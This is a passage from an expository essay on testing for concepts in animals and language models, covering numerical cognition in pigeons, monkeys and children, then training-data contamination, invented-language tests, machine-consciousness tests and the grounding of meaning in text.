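| Ratios on a linear scale | 2 and 2 | 2.5 and 1.6 |
| Differences on a logarithmic scale (base 2) | 1 and 1 | 1.32 and 0.68 |

A rat should switch where the two figures are equal, so the result rules out only the first row. Weber's law doesn't distinguish between the other two. On a linear scale, it follows if the errors grow in proportion to the number, as in the model of the pecking pigeons. On a logarithmic scale, it follows if the errors stay the same size, because 40 and 50 are as far apart there as 8 and 10. In *The neural basis of the Weber–Fechner law*, Dehaene doubted that behaviour alone could ever separate the two hypotheses.

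The hypotheses make different predictions about subtraction. *Avian Visual Cognition* retells a hunters' tale, no doubt apocryphal, about a crow that saw hunters enter a hiding place and stayed away until they had all left. The hunters could not fool it until there were six of them. If five hunters went in and four came out, the crow would have to subtract four from five to know that one was still inside, unless it remembered each hunter.

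### The subtracting pigeons

Brannon, Wusthoff and colleagues, a team that included Gallistel, gave pigeons a problem of this form in *Numerical Subtraction in the Pigeon* (2001). A pigeon pecked the middle one of three keys, and every so often its pecks made a light flash in the food hopper. After some number of flashes, T, the middle key went dark and the two side keys lit up. The bird could then finish on either side key:

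- The standard key always required S more flashes before the bird could eat.
- The "number-left" key required I − T more flashes, where I was a fixed total.

In the first condition, the number-left key required a total of 8 flashes (I), including those the bird had already produced, and the standard key required 4 more (S). After 6 flashes, the bird needed 2 more on the number-left key and 4 more on the standard key, so it should choose number-left. After 2 flashes, it needed 6 more on the number-left key, so the standard key was better. After 4 flashes, it needed 4 more on either key, so the two were equally good.

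A pigeon that compared I − T with S on a linear scale should be indifferent when T = I − S. If it instead subtracted positions on a logarithmic scale, it would compare log I − log T with log S, so it should be indifferent when T = I/S. The team varied I and S, keeping I at twice S.

| I | S | Indifferent at, if linear | Indifferent at, if logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
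| 12 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The exact figure in the last column depends on where the logarithmic scale starts, but it should be the same for every S. Instead, the point of indifference rose in proportion to S for all four pigeons. The birds were not judging by time either. Each flash took 4 to 12 pecks, so they spent very different amounts of time on the same number of flashes, yet their choices after a given number of flashes hardly varied with the time spent.

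But the pigeons may not have subtracted. In some trials only one side key lit up and the bird had to use it, so the birds experienced both keys after each number of flashes. A pigeon could learn that the number-left key brings a reward sooner after 6 flashes, and the standard key does after 2. Critics have made a similar objection to the timing experiment that inspired this one. When I and S changed, the pigeons had at least ten daily sessions with the new values, and the analysis used the last five, so they had time to learn seven or so new facts about which key brought a reward sooner.

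This explanation predicts the same results whether the bird's scale is linear or logarithmic. A better test would be to teach a bird new values of I and S separately, then examine its first few choices when it has to combine them. The experiment is strong evidence that pigeons can keep track of the number of flashes, but weaker evidence that they subtract.

Evidence from neurons favours the logarithmic scale. Andreas Nieder and Earl Miller recorded from brain cells in two monkeys as they compared numbers of dots. These cells respond most strongly to particular numbers, as similar cells in crows do. Dehaene reports that graphs of the cells' responses were lopsided on a linear scale but symmetrical and equally wide for every number on a logarithmic one. The evidence was not conclusive because a power function, another kind of compressed scale, fitted only slightly worse. Ditz and Nieder (2016)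 found that crows also judged numbers from 1 to 30 as if on a logarithmic scale.

Gallistel's criterion doesn't require a linear scale, as the slide rule shows. An animal with logarithmic representations could still subtract correctly if its brain used an operation other than taking the distance between them. The experiments on scale are therefore evidence about how animals might calculate, but the criterion depends mainly on whether they get new problems right.

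### New numbers and new sums

Elizabeth Brannon and Herbert Terrace (1998) trained two rhesus monkeys to touch four displays in order, from one item to four. The items varied in size, shape and colour. The monkeys could then order new displays, but they might only have learned a fixed sequence of four labels. So the experimenters tested them on pairs of displays with five to nine items, without rewarding correct answers. The monkeys chose the smaller number first about 75% of the time.

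A monkey with only separate labels for one, two, three and four would not know how to order seven and nine. If the precautions against other cues were good enough, these monkeys must have used some representation of which numbers are larger. Brannon and Terrace later tried to train a monkey to touch the numbers in the arbitrary order 3, 1, 4, 2, and it failed to learn. *Pigeons on Par with Primates in Numerical Competence* (Scarf, Hayne and Colombo, 2011) reported that pigeons can also learn abstract numerical rules. After learning to order one to three items, the birds could order larger numbers.

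Adding numbers requires more than ordering them. Duane Rumbaugh and colleagues offered two chimpanzees a choice between two trays, each holding two piles of chocolates. The chimpanzees nearly always took the tray with the larger total, even when the largest single pile was on the other tray. Gallistel was cautious about whether chimpanzees that seem to add really do. A chimpanzee could choose the right tray without adding, by treating all the chocolates on each tray as one lot and picking the bigger lot.

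Sarah Boysen and Gary Berntson avoided this difficulty with a chimpanzee named Sheba, who had learned to walk round a set of hiding places, find the oranges in them and choose the digit for the total. When the experimenters replaced the oranges with cards showing digits, she still chose the digit for the total without further training, although there were no oranges for her to see as one group. But her totals went no higher than four, so there were very few sums to get right, and she was one animal with years of training.

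Cantlon and Brannon (2007) used larger totals. They showed monkeys two sets of dots, one after the other, then let them choose between two displays, one of which had as many dots as the two sets combined. The monkeys were right 76% of the time, and college students who had no time to count were right 94% of the time. The monkeys might still have pictured the two sets as one and estimated how many dots it had.

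Another experiment made that less likely by using symbols. Rhesus monkeys learned that each of 26 symbols stood for a different number of drops of liquid, from 0 to 25. They learned to judge a pair of symbols by its total, and could do the same with a new set of symbols. Since they had not practised those combinations, they could not have memorised the answers. This comes close to what Gallistel asked for, because the monkeys combined symbols according to what each one stood for. It is still unclear whether they were adding numbers of drops or amounts of drink.

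There is good evidence that some animals use the order of numbers, and reasonable evidence that monkeys can add quantities approximately. *Common Representations of Abstract Quantities*, an earlier review, said it was unclear whether these abilities amounted to a true concept of number. Whether they do depends partly on the results of further experiments and partly on what one means by number.

### Quantity and number

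Núñez, in *Is There Really an Evolved Capacity for Number?* (2017), thinks that psychologists have given animals too much credit by using the word "number" loosely. He proposes minimal criteria for number, including that a number represents an exact quantity, can be combined with other numbers by definite operations, and has a symbol. For example, seven plus three is exactly ten, and seven is always different from eight. He calls the abilities that infants and animals share "quantical" to distinguish them from numerical abilities.

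Núñez compares arithmetic with snowboarding. People need an evolved sense of balance to snowboard, but it would be silly to call balance an early form of snowboarding. He argues that people likewise needed an ability to judge quantities before they could invent numbers, but they also needed language, symbols and a practical interest in exact amounts. He cites a survey of 189 Aboriginal Australian languages, 139 of which have no number word above three or four. He also thinks we can learn little about what evolved from laboratory training. In one experiment, monkeys needed over four months and 20,000 trials to reach 75% accuracy at telling apart numbers in a ratio of 3 to 4.

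This is a good argument against saying that evolution gave animals arithmetic, but a weaker one against saying that any animal has a concept of number, since people can also acquire concepts through long training. Requiring a symbol also rules out most animals before they are tested, much as Davidson's requirement of language did for concepts in general. Exactness is a more interesting criterion, because an experiment could show whether an animal always treats eight as different from seven, and animals usually don't.

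dos Santos (2023), in *Non-Numerical Methods of Assessing Numerosity and the Existence of the Number Sense*, objects even to the step from responding to numerosity to having number. For him, numerosity is a magnitude, like length, and numbers are a scale for measuring it, like metres. Someone who wants to know whether there are enough chairs for a meeting can ask everyone to sit down. If nobody is left standing and no chair is empty, there are as many chairs as people, and she has found this out without using a number. If someone asks her later how many people came, she can point to the chairs and say "that many".

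Gallistel's requirement to calculate was meant to distinguish having number from just responding to numerosity, but the example can be extended to calculation. Suppose a shepherd keeps a heap of beans for each of two fields, with one bean per sheep. If he pours the heaps together, he has one bean for every sheep in the two fields, so the heaps add as numbers do. By Gallistel's criterion, a brain that did this with internal tallies and used the result would be calculating with number. dos Santos would say that it was still only tallying, because it had no ordered series of symbols. Since they would agree about everything the brain did, they would disagree only about whether to call it number.

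The psychologist Susan Carey objects that the approximate number system cannot represent the natural numbers (1, 2, 3 and so on), because it is too coarse to distinguish eight from nine. It also represents five and six as more alike than four and five. This obscures an essential feature of the natural numbers, that each is exactly one more than the last.

Clarke and Beck reply that accuracy declines smoothly as numbers get closer in ratio, and that even 999 and 1,000 might be distinguishable above chance after enough trials. They also deny that an animal must be sensitive to everything essential about a thing to represent it. Water is essentially H₂O, but people thought about water long before they knew that. Vision represents distance even though it is poor at telling 80 centimetres from 81, and nobody concludes that people see "distancosity" instead.

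Clarke and Beck also propose that the number sense represents rational numbers such as 3.5, which are ratios of whole numbers. In one of the experiments they cite, infants of 10 to 12 months chose between two hidden lollipops, each taken from a different jar. One jar held 16 pink and 4 black lollipops, and the other held 24 pink and 96 black. Infants who preferred pink went for the lollipop from the first jar, although the second had more pink ones. Apes behave similarly. The infants might have compared areas of colour, but experiments that controlled for area also found sensitivity to ratios. Gallistel and Rochel Gelman had proposed that the system represents all real numbers, including √2, but Clarke and Beck know of no behaviour that would support this.

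Their defence succeeds against the claim that an imprecise representation can't be about number. But they concede that the number sense represents numbers non-conceptually. On their view, an animal can perceive that there are about seven apples without having the concept of seven that an adult uses in arithmetic. So Carey could still be right about concepts.

The argument has continued in much the same terms. In 2025 Elena Lorenzi, Dmitry Kobylkov and Giorgio Vallortigara argued that the brain has an innate sense of number, citing species that distinguish numerosities early in life and neurons that respond to them. The 2026 recordings from pigeons as they matched displays showed such neurons in another brain area. Critics such as dos Santos can accept all of this and still deny that the neurons represent number, so finding more of them would not change their minds. Gallistel needs evidence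 of what the brain does with the neurons' responses, which is still scarcer than evidence that the responses exist.

### Children who can count but cannot give three

Young children, by contrast, learn the number words first. Many two- and three-year-olds can recite "one, two, three, four, five" and point to one toy for each word. In the early 1990s Karen Wynn asked such children to give her a certain number of toys from a pile, a task now called Give-a-Number. When she asked for three, many just grabbed a handful.

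At first the children could give one toy when asked for one, but gave an arbitrary larger number for every other number word. Some months later they could also give two, and later still three. Then, usually between three and four years old, they worked out how to use counting to give the right number, and could give as many toys as they could count. Psychologists call this learning the cardinality principle, the rule that the last word of a count is the number of things counted.

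A child can answer "How many?" correctly before she understands counting. After counting five toys, she may say "five" because she has learned that adults want to hear the last word again. The question is therefore a poor test of understanding. Give-a-Number is a better one because the child starts from a number word and has to produce a set of that size.

Gelman and Gallistel argued in 1978 that young children understand the principles of counting but make mistakes because counting is demanding to carry out. To hand over three toys, a child has to remember the number, keep count and stop. But Wynn also showed children two pictures and asked them only to point to the one with, for example, three fish. Children who could give just one toy could find the picture of three fish if the other picture had one fish, but they guessed if it had two. This makes clumsiness or poor memory an unlikely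 explanation for their mistakes, and it shows that the children knew "three" meant some number other than one.

Unlike children, the chimpanzee Ai never seems to have discovered the cardinality principle. She eventually learned the digits up to nine, but each new one took her about as much training as the one before. A child who has learned the principle doesn't need separate lessons for five, six and seven. According to Núñez, though, children take years more to generalise the rule that every number has a successor.

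## Language models have read about the concepts they are tested on

A two-year-old who recites "one, two, three" has picked up a small part of what adults say about number, and a language model has picked up far more. The text it was trained on probably includes arithmetic lessons, parents' stories about children learning to count, and psychologists' accounts of how they test those children. The first thing to ask about a language model is therefore whether its training text included research on the concept being tested, a question that doesn't arise for animals such as crows.

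### Copies, variants and descriptions

Training text can carry a model past a test in three ways:

- It may contain the test's own questions or answers. Researchers call this contamination.
- It may contain close variants, such as the same questions with other names and numbers.
- It may describe the concept and show how people who have it talk.

One of the sums that the horse Hans tapped out was 2/5 plus 1/2. A language model given this sum may have already seen it with its answer. It may produce something that resembles the answers to thousands of similar sums it has seen. Or it may have read a textbook's explanation of how to add fractions.

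Developers can look for contamination by searching the training text for strings of words that also appear in the test, then deleting those passages or dropping the affected questions. This deals with copied test items, but it often misses variants with new names and numbers, which share few long strings with the originals. Pigeon researchers had the same problem with new photographs that resembled the old ones. Descriptions are even harder to catch. A widow's memoir may share no sentence with a test for the concept of death, yet a model can learn from it how someone with that concept talks.

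In the earlier example, with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1, a pass raised the probability of the concept from 0.5 to 0.9. Suppose that a model without the concept has read enough to pass with probability 0.8. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, and a pass raises the probability from 0.5 only to about 0.53. A failure is also weaker evidence, since it lowers the probability to 0.33 instead of 0.1. It would take 19 passes on independent tests of this quality to provide as much evidence as one pass on the original test, and the tests would not be independent, because the same reading helps with all of them.

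But people also learn concepts from explanations, so reading a description isn't always cheating. Someone who reads how to add fractions and then gets new sums right has met Gallistel's requirement, since there is hardly any way to get them right except by calculating. Tests about grief or pain are different, because a model can predict what a grieving person would say from what other grieving people have said, without needing to grasp what grief is. Whether a model could ever acquire such concepts from reading alone is a separate question.

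### Inventing the test material

One way to deal with copies and variants is to write a test unlike anything in the training text. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, using rules for invented languages. Emily Bender and her co-authors introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2021, and people often use it to mean that language models only string together words that tend to occur near one another. Zimmerman and colleagues wanted tasks in which stringing words together this way would produce the wrong answer. They described each language in plain English, gave no examples of correct output, and collected 50 answers per task from each of five systems: GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, Qwen, and Qwen with written reasoning before its answer.

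The simplest task used pairs of letters that are rare in English. A model might repeat such pairs merely because they appeared in its instructions, so the task had three versions. In the first, the model wrote an ordinary story. In the second, it saw a list of rare pairs but still had to write an ordinary story. In the third, it saw the same list, was told that the pairs were the building blocks of a new language, and had to write a story in that language. The table gives the median share of a story's letter pairs that came from the list, excluding any commentary around the story.

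| Model | Ordinary story | Pairs listed, ordinary story | Pairs listed as a new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |

Showing the models the pairs had a small effect, but telling them to use the pairs had a very large one. Llama, which had no post-training, hardly used the pairs in any version.

In a second task, the models had to add an irrelevant verb to each verb in a story and mark it with the ending -qw. Verbs that occur close together in English usually have related meanings. When the instructions also required the extra verb to be unrelated in meaning, all the models chose less similar verbs, though they varied a good deal in how often they included the ending.

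The hardest task was translation between two invented languages. In one, -qw marked the past, -jx the present and -kz the future. In the other, -jx marked the past, -kz the present and -qw the future. A model that copied the endings would get every tense wrong. The models had to combine about 15 such rules, covering word order, possession, kinship and tense. All five systems came closer to the correct translation than random strings did, and Qwen with reasoning sometimes matched it exactly. Another version used mostly digits and punctuation, so that the correct answer shared no characters with the question. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the median score was 0.65 for Qwen with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama. None of these models is recent, so the low scores are weak evidence about current ones.

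To check whether the models could have seen the tasks before, the team searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their questions and answers. Only one string appeared, a few times and in unrelated contexts, so contamination is very unlikely. Close variants are also unlikely, because the rules conflict with almost everything people write, and a system that relied on resemblance would almost never produce an exact translation.

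So these are good tests of whether a model can apply a rule that it has never seen anyone apply, but weaker tests of the concepts that the rules mention. A program could match the words "past tense" in one list with the same words in the other and replace -qw with -jx, without representing anything about time. Gallistel would call the tense a nominal representation here, since it works only as a label. Inventing a language rules out copies and variants of the test questions, but the models had still read many descriptions of tense, mothers and possession before they saw the invented endings for them.

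### Consciousness

Written descriptions of a concept weaken a test for it most when what the subject says is nearly all the evidence. This is roughly true of consciousness, or subjective experience. People have written a great deal about their experiences, and experimenters cannot check a speaker's report of an experience the way they can count the oranges a chimpanzee found.

Having experiences is different from having the concept of experience. A dog presumably feels pain, but it may never think of pain as a kind of experience. People disagree about whether something could have the concept without ever having had an experience. If a model passes a test by talking well about consciousness, the result might be evidence of the concept, of experience, of both or of neither.

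In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said that he had detected consciousness in the company's language model LaMDA. He relied heavily on what it said about itself, including that it felt happy or sad at times. He had asked LaMDA whether it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient. Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, describes how Reed Berkowitz asked another model, GPT-3, whether it would like more people at Google to know that it was not sentient, and on some runs it agreed. Chalmers adds that LaMDA had learned from a giant collection of text in which people talk about consciousness, so its ability to imitate them is little evidence that it is conscious.

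Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch, philosophers of animal minds, named this the gaming problem in 2023. Researchers test whether crabs feel pain by looking for behaviour such as tending a wound or giving up a good shelter to escape electric shocks. This behaviour is evidence partly because a crab doesn't know what researchers count as evidence. A language model's training text, however, contains the researchers' criteria and many accounts of people who meet them. The model can game a test without planning to deceive, because training rewards it for continuing text as people would, and people's text is full of the signs that other people look for.

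Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, list two further influences on what models say about themselves. The people who rate a model's answers during post-training may prefer that it claim to have experiences or deny having them, and developers may instruct it to do either. Any of these influences is enough to make a system without experiences produce fluent statements about having them.

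### Keeping the model from reading about it

The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed a way round this in 2017, in Scientific American's *Is Anyone Home?*. They start from the observation that nearly every adult quickly understands stories in which minds swap bodies, leave them or survive death. They think that such ideas would be extremely hard to grasp for something that had never had an experience, much as a Bach concerto would be for someone deaf from birth. Their AI Consciousness Test therefore examines how readily a machine takes to these ideas. It has four levels:

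- The machine says whether it thinks of itself as anything more than its physical self.
- It discusses body swaps, ghosts and life after death.
- It reasons about philosophical questions, such as why there is experience at all.
- It invents a concept of this kind without any human prompting.

Schneider and Turner's test counts only if the machine has not learned the answers from people. They would therefore keep the machine in a "box", with no access to the internet and no information about experience or neuroscience, at least until the test was over. They think passing is sufficient evidence of consciousness but not necessary, since babies and animals would fail.

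Chalmers challenged engineers to meet this condition by building a language model that describes features of consciousness even though it "wasn't trained on anything in the vicinity". He thinks success would be at least somewhat stronger evidence than anything LaMDA said.

Schneider does not think current chatbots have met the condition. She has written in Scientific American that they have absorbed research on consciousness and people's hopes and anxieties, and so contain maps of concepts, including consciousness, that mirror our own. But in *Which AI's Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters*, she says that models like ChatGPT are not conscious. On this view, a machine can get something close to the concept from reading, without the experience. The box matters so much to her test because a machine's grasp of the concept is a sign of experience only if the machine could not have got the concept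 any other way.

Udell and Schwitzgebel (2021), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, raise a practical difficulty. One sample question in Schneider's book is "Could you survive the permanent deletion of your program?" The question avoids words like "soul" and "mind", but the machine still has to know what surviving is, and it needs words for fear or sadness to react as a conscious being might. A machine that knows too little cannot understand the questions, while a clever machine that knows too much can work out what people want to hear. Udell and Schwitzgebel say that the test has to hit an "epistemic sweet spot" between the two, and nobody knows how wide that is.

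Suppose, using invented figures, that the box cuts the chance that an unconscious machine passes from 0.8 to 0.02. It also cuts the chance that a conscious machine passes from 0.9 to 0.2, because most such machines would lack the words. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the probability that the machine is conscious from 0.5 to 0.91, while a failure lowers it only to 0.45. This is what Schneider and Turner meant by a test that is sufficient but not necessary, and it works only while an unconscious machine's chance of passing stays very small.

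Udell and Schwitzgebel call their other objection the audience problem. People want such a test because they worry that a machine could behave as if it were conscious while having the wrong sort of internal processes. If a boxed machine passes, one explanation is that it is conscious, but each of its answers will also have a mechanical explanation. The same is true of people, but the mechanism behind their answers is presumably what makes them conscious, so the two explanations do not compete. Someone who doubts that silicon can support experience will think the explanations do compete for the machine and will stay unconvinced, while someone without such worries did not need the test. In Nautilus' *This Test for Machine Consciousness Has an Audience Problem*, they ask who would have the "specifically middling skepticism" needed both to want the test and to be convinced by it.

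There may be more such people than this suggests. Someone might have no settled view about silicon and worry only that chatbots repeat what they have read. The box addresses exactly that worry, so it should change her view considerably. Udell and Schwitzgebel also require that no good rival explanation be possible, now or later. That is fair if passing is meant to settle the matter, but too strict if it is only meant to raise the probability. They accept that the test could be useful to theorists with suitable views.

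### Where a chatbot's denials come from

Most chatbots now deny that they are conscious, and people sometimes cite these denials as if they were conclusive. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced such statements back through the training of two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers had published their training text and saved copies of the models from different points in training. Pythia learned from the Pile, a collection of text assembled before chatbot transcripts were common. OLMo 2 learned from more recent text, for which Šekrst used a close stand-in called Dolma. OLMo 2's developers then tuned it on example dialogues, and then on pairs of answers marked as better and worse.

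She counted certain phrases in each body of text. The figures are occurrences per billion tokens.

| Phrase | Pile | Dolma | Example dialogues | Pairs of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as an AI language model | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| I don't have feelings | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| I don't have time | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

OLMo picked up the denial of feelings from example dialogues rather than from web pages about chatbots, where Šekrst had expected it to come from. She prompted saved copies of the model with "As an AI language model, I don't have" and looked at the probabilities of six possible next words. After four trillion tokens of ordinary text, the model gave "access" a probability of 0.96 and "feelings" about 0.001. After the example dialogues, which contained only 0.65 billion tokens, the probability of "feelings" was 0.25. Before this tuning, the model could write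 stories in which a chatbot talked about itself, and nearly three quarters of its first-person statements as an AI came in response to prompts for such stories. Training on the dialogues made the model write as the chatbot by default.

The finished model's answers were inconsistent. When asked whether it was conscious, it answered no in 23 of 25 responses. When Šekrst demanded one word and no hedging, it answered no 15 times and yes 9 times. When she told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it answered yes 19 times. When she asked it for a diary entry as itself, 24 of 25 entries described a human day, with walks by a river and birdsong in the morning. Some of these requests differ in more than wording; a diary entry, for example, invites invention. A stricter comparison used ten questions about inner life, with and without a preface telling the model that it had none. It answered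 that it had no inner life in 92% of responses with the preface and 59% without. Removing the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak also undid much of the training. On the same questions without the preface, removing the markers raised claims of an inner life from 8% to 32%.

Šekrst argues that a report is evidence for a state only if the state played some part in producing the report. A recording of someone saying that it is raining is not evidence about today's weather. Her tracing explains the form of the denials without mentioning any inner state, and nobody has shown that such a state also contributes. If a model would deny being conscious equally often whether it was conscious or not, the denial has a likelihood ratio of 1. The same is true of a trained claim to be conscious, and would be true of a trained expression of uncertainty, such as Anthropic's published guidelines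 might produce by requesting uncertainty on this point.

Her models had at most 1.4 billion parameters. Commercial chatbots have far more and go through much longer post-training. The tracing also provides little evidence about whether a model has the concept of consciousness, since a company spokesman can recite a line about a product and still understand it.

Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, studied larger models, with up to 120 billion parameters. They asked more than a hundred questions about humans, language models in general and the model itself. The models attributed consciousness to humans but denied being conscious themselves. Kaiser and Enderby then trained classifiers on the models' internal activity to detect answers that contradicted what a model believed, and found no clear evidence that the denials did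 so. They note that this finding concerns what a model believes, in a functional sense, about its sentience, not whether it is sentient. Training could have given the models this belief as well as the words to express it.

### How much text has to go

Schneider and Turner's box has to keep out whatever would teach a machine the concept, and experiments with simpler targets suggest how hard that is. In 2024 Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald studied a rare English construction in which "a" goes with a plural noun, as in "a beautiful five days". They removed every instance from a training text of about 100 million words and trained small language models on the rest. The models still scored the construction higher than scrambled versions such as "a five beautiful days". The models had apparently generalised from more common phrases like "a few days", because they did worse when Misra and Mahowald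 removed those phrases too.

The models had never seen the construction, so they could not have succeeded by copying it, and they generalised as one hopes a learner will. But the result also means that removing something from the training text does not remove what models can learn about it from related text. If a model trained without any sentences about consciousness began to discuss it, a sceptic could say that it had put the idea together from text about pain, dreams and ghosts.

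Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, measured how much text must be removed from the training data before a fact is really unseen. They took a model trained on English and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian text, from which they had removed 500 facts, such as that Albert Einstein died in Princeton. They then tested it in Persian with five-option multiple-choice questions. The facts that a model got wrong in English help show what the Persian text taught it, since it is unlikely to have carried those over.

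| Persian training text | Share of text removed | Correct in Persian, when wrong in English |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0% | 32.1% |
| Without sentences naming both Einstein and Princeton | 0.6% | 30.1% |
| Without any sentence naming Einstein | 8.5% | 24.4% |
| None (English-only model) | – | 24.1% |

Removing the sentences that named both halves of a fact made little difference to the score. Oji and colleagues suspect that the models pieced the facts together across sentences, for example when one sentence named Einstein and the next said that he died in Princeton. The score fell to that of a model with no Persian training only when every sentence naming the person or thing was removed. Removing a similar amount of other text at random barely changed overall accuracy in Persian, so the smaller training text did not cause the drop.

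Even then, the models could use looser clues. A Persian name, for example, is enough to suggest an Iranian city. The figures above come from questions whose wrong answers were close to the right one, such as other Iranian cities for an Iranian poet. When the wrong answers were picked at random from the same category, overall accuracy in Persian rose from 32% to 42% for the model that had never seen the names in Persian.

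These were facts about particular people and things, which have names that a program can search for. Hiding 437 of them required removing 8.5% of the text. A program can't find every use of a concept by searching for a name. To hide the concept of experience, one would have to remove text containing "hurts", "looks", "afraid" and "dreamt" as well as "conscious" and "soul", which would eliminate nearly every novel, letter and conversation. A model trained on what was left, mostly tables and manuals, might be unable to talk about anything, so we could conclude nothing from its failure to talk about consciousness.

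Training a model only on text from before a concept emerged is a cleaner filter, for concepts that can be dated. Researchers in Zurich and Cologne have trained a family of models called Ranke-4B, the earliest of them only on text from 1913 or before. Such a model cannot have read about the neutron, which James Chadwick discovered in 1932, so an experimenter could explain neutrons to it and test how it uses the explanation. Pythia is a milder case, since there were hardly any chatbots for it to read about. Only 62 of the 42,500 passages it produced had a speaker who claimed to be an AI, and Šekrst judged all of them accidental. But no cut-off date would work for consciousness, because people have written about spirits and the afterlife for about as long as they have written stories.

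Perez and Long suggest relying less on withholding training data. They would train a model to answer many questions about itself that researchers can check, such as how likely it is to get a certain problem right. They would also filter the data or adjust the training to weaken the model's tendency to imitate people. If it then answered new kinds of checkable questions correctly, its answers about pain or desire might deserve more trust. They are not confident that this would work, because accuracy on checkable questions may not carry over to uncheckable ones.

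Withholding a concept from a machine's training data also holds the machine to a stricter standard than we apply to people. Children learn to talk about feelings from adults, and few of them would invent the concept of consciousness if they grew up alone. Šekrst accepts that people learn to talk about feelings this way, but she thinks their reports count as evidence because we can check them against something else. For instance, the reports change with the strength of a stimulus and stop under anaesthesia.

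## Whether a concept can be acquired from text alone

Even if a language model passed a test that prior reading could not invalidate, it might still lack the concept being tested. A model trained only on text has no direct experience of the things it reads about, whereas a child who hears about dogs also meets them. Researchers are divided on how much this matters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers in which about half thought that a model could come to understand language, in more than a trivial sense, from text alone.

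### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a concept cannot be acquired from text alone, and illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it is good at finding patterns and learns to predict how B will reply. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

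The octopus manages small talk easily. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can answer "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that about similar messages. But it could not build the catapult, since it does not know which things are coconuts or ropes. When a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon from the few sticks she has, the octopus has no idea what she means. If A survived the attack, she would discover the deception.

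Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and what people use them to communicate, which is about something outside language. The octopus in their thought experiment intercepts messages between two people, so it receives only the expressions. Similarly, a model trained on computer programs without their inputs or outputs would have no way to learn how to run them, however many programs it was trained on.

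The octopus story combines two abilities. To find a coconut in a pile, the octopus has to connect a word with something it can see or feel. To help A use her sticks against the bear, it only has to send the right words. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a model from 2019, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears because they were trained on far more text about them than two islanders would ever exchange. Bender and Koller thought that a system with only text would have to memorise a reply to everything people might say, but models that follow the rules of newly invented languages are doing more than that. Giving advice about the bear is therefore no longer a good example of what text cannot teach, though picking out a coconut still is.

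### Meaning something by a word

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give a different argument, based on speakers' intentions. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks she sees an animal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and takes her to mean that. What she said still seems false, because she meant the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the meaning of all words depends on speakers' intentions in this way, since a string of letters could in principle mean anything.

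These intentions need not be conscious. Sita only needs to have a separate concept for each sort of bat, and one of them must explain why she said what she did. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that language models meet even this condition. In their view, a model learns only to predict tokens, and it has the same code for "bat" in either sense. They compare its output to a line traced in the sand by an ant that happens to look like a sentence. The ant has said nothing, though people can read a meaning into the line and may even learn something true by doing so.

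The claim about the code for "bat" is true only of a model's first step. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain that a model starts with a general-purpose list of numbers for each token and adjusts it, layer by layer, to fit the surrounding words. So the "bat" in a sentence about caves can end up with different numbers from the "bat" in a sentence about cricket. If that difference affects what the model writes next, the model has something rather like Sita's two concepts. Millière and Buckner also call it a fallacy to conclude that a model trained to predict tokens can do nothing else.

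Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still object that a list of numbers could stand for anything, but the same is true of the firing of Sita's nerve cells, and something has to make that firing about bats. If it is about bats because she has dealt with real ones, then their argument, like the octopus story, relies on a lack of contact with the world.

### A place among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that contact with things is an optional part of meaning. Nobody has seen a perpetual motion machine, but people understand the phrase. Even the concept of a postage stamp depends little on how stamps look. A country could issue stamps made of glass, or stamps bigger than a house for very large packages. They would still be stamps, because people would pay for them and attach them to things they wanted delivered.

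On this view, a concept's meaning lies largely in its conceptual role, or its relations to other concepts. Peacocke's account of "and" is a precise example. Text is good evidence about these relations because people who had the concepts wrote it, much as the moon's movements are evidence about gravity. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that language models have probably learned part of what many words mean. The octopus has too, though it doesn't know what a coconut looks like. Its concept of a coconut is less rich than ours, as people's concept of water was less rich before they knew its chemistry.

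However, relations alone may not settle what a concept is about. Suppose a learner knows only the order of the colours around a circle, so that orange comes between red and yellow. If every colour changed places with the one opposite it, the order would be the same. Reading that blood is red would not help a learner who could not recognise blood.

A few examples might be enough to link words to the things they refer to, though. Piantadosi and Hill cite work by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick in which language models could match colour words to real colours after seeing a few pairings. If the octopus needed only a handful of labelled objects before it could find the coconut, it would be odd to say that it had learned nothing about coconuts from the cable.

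Millière and Buckner raise two further problems. First, Ned Block, a philosopher who developed the theory, thought that a concept's role had to include links to the senses and to behaviour, which language models lack in any ordinary form. Second, if a concept is defined by all its relations, changing one belief could change every concept, so it is hard to see how two people could share one. A defender could say that similar roles are enough for sharing, but would then have to say how similar they must be.

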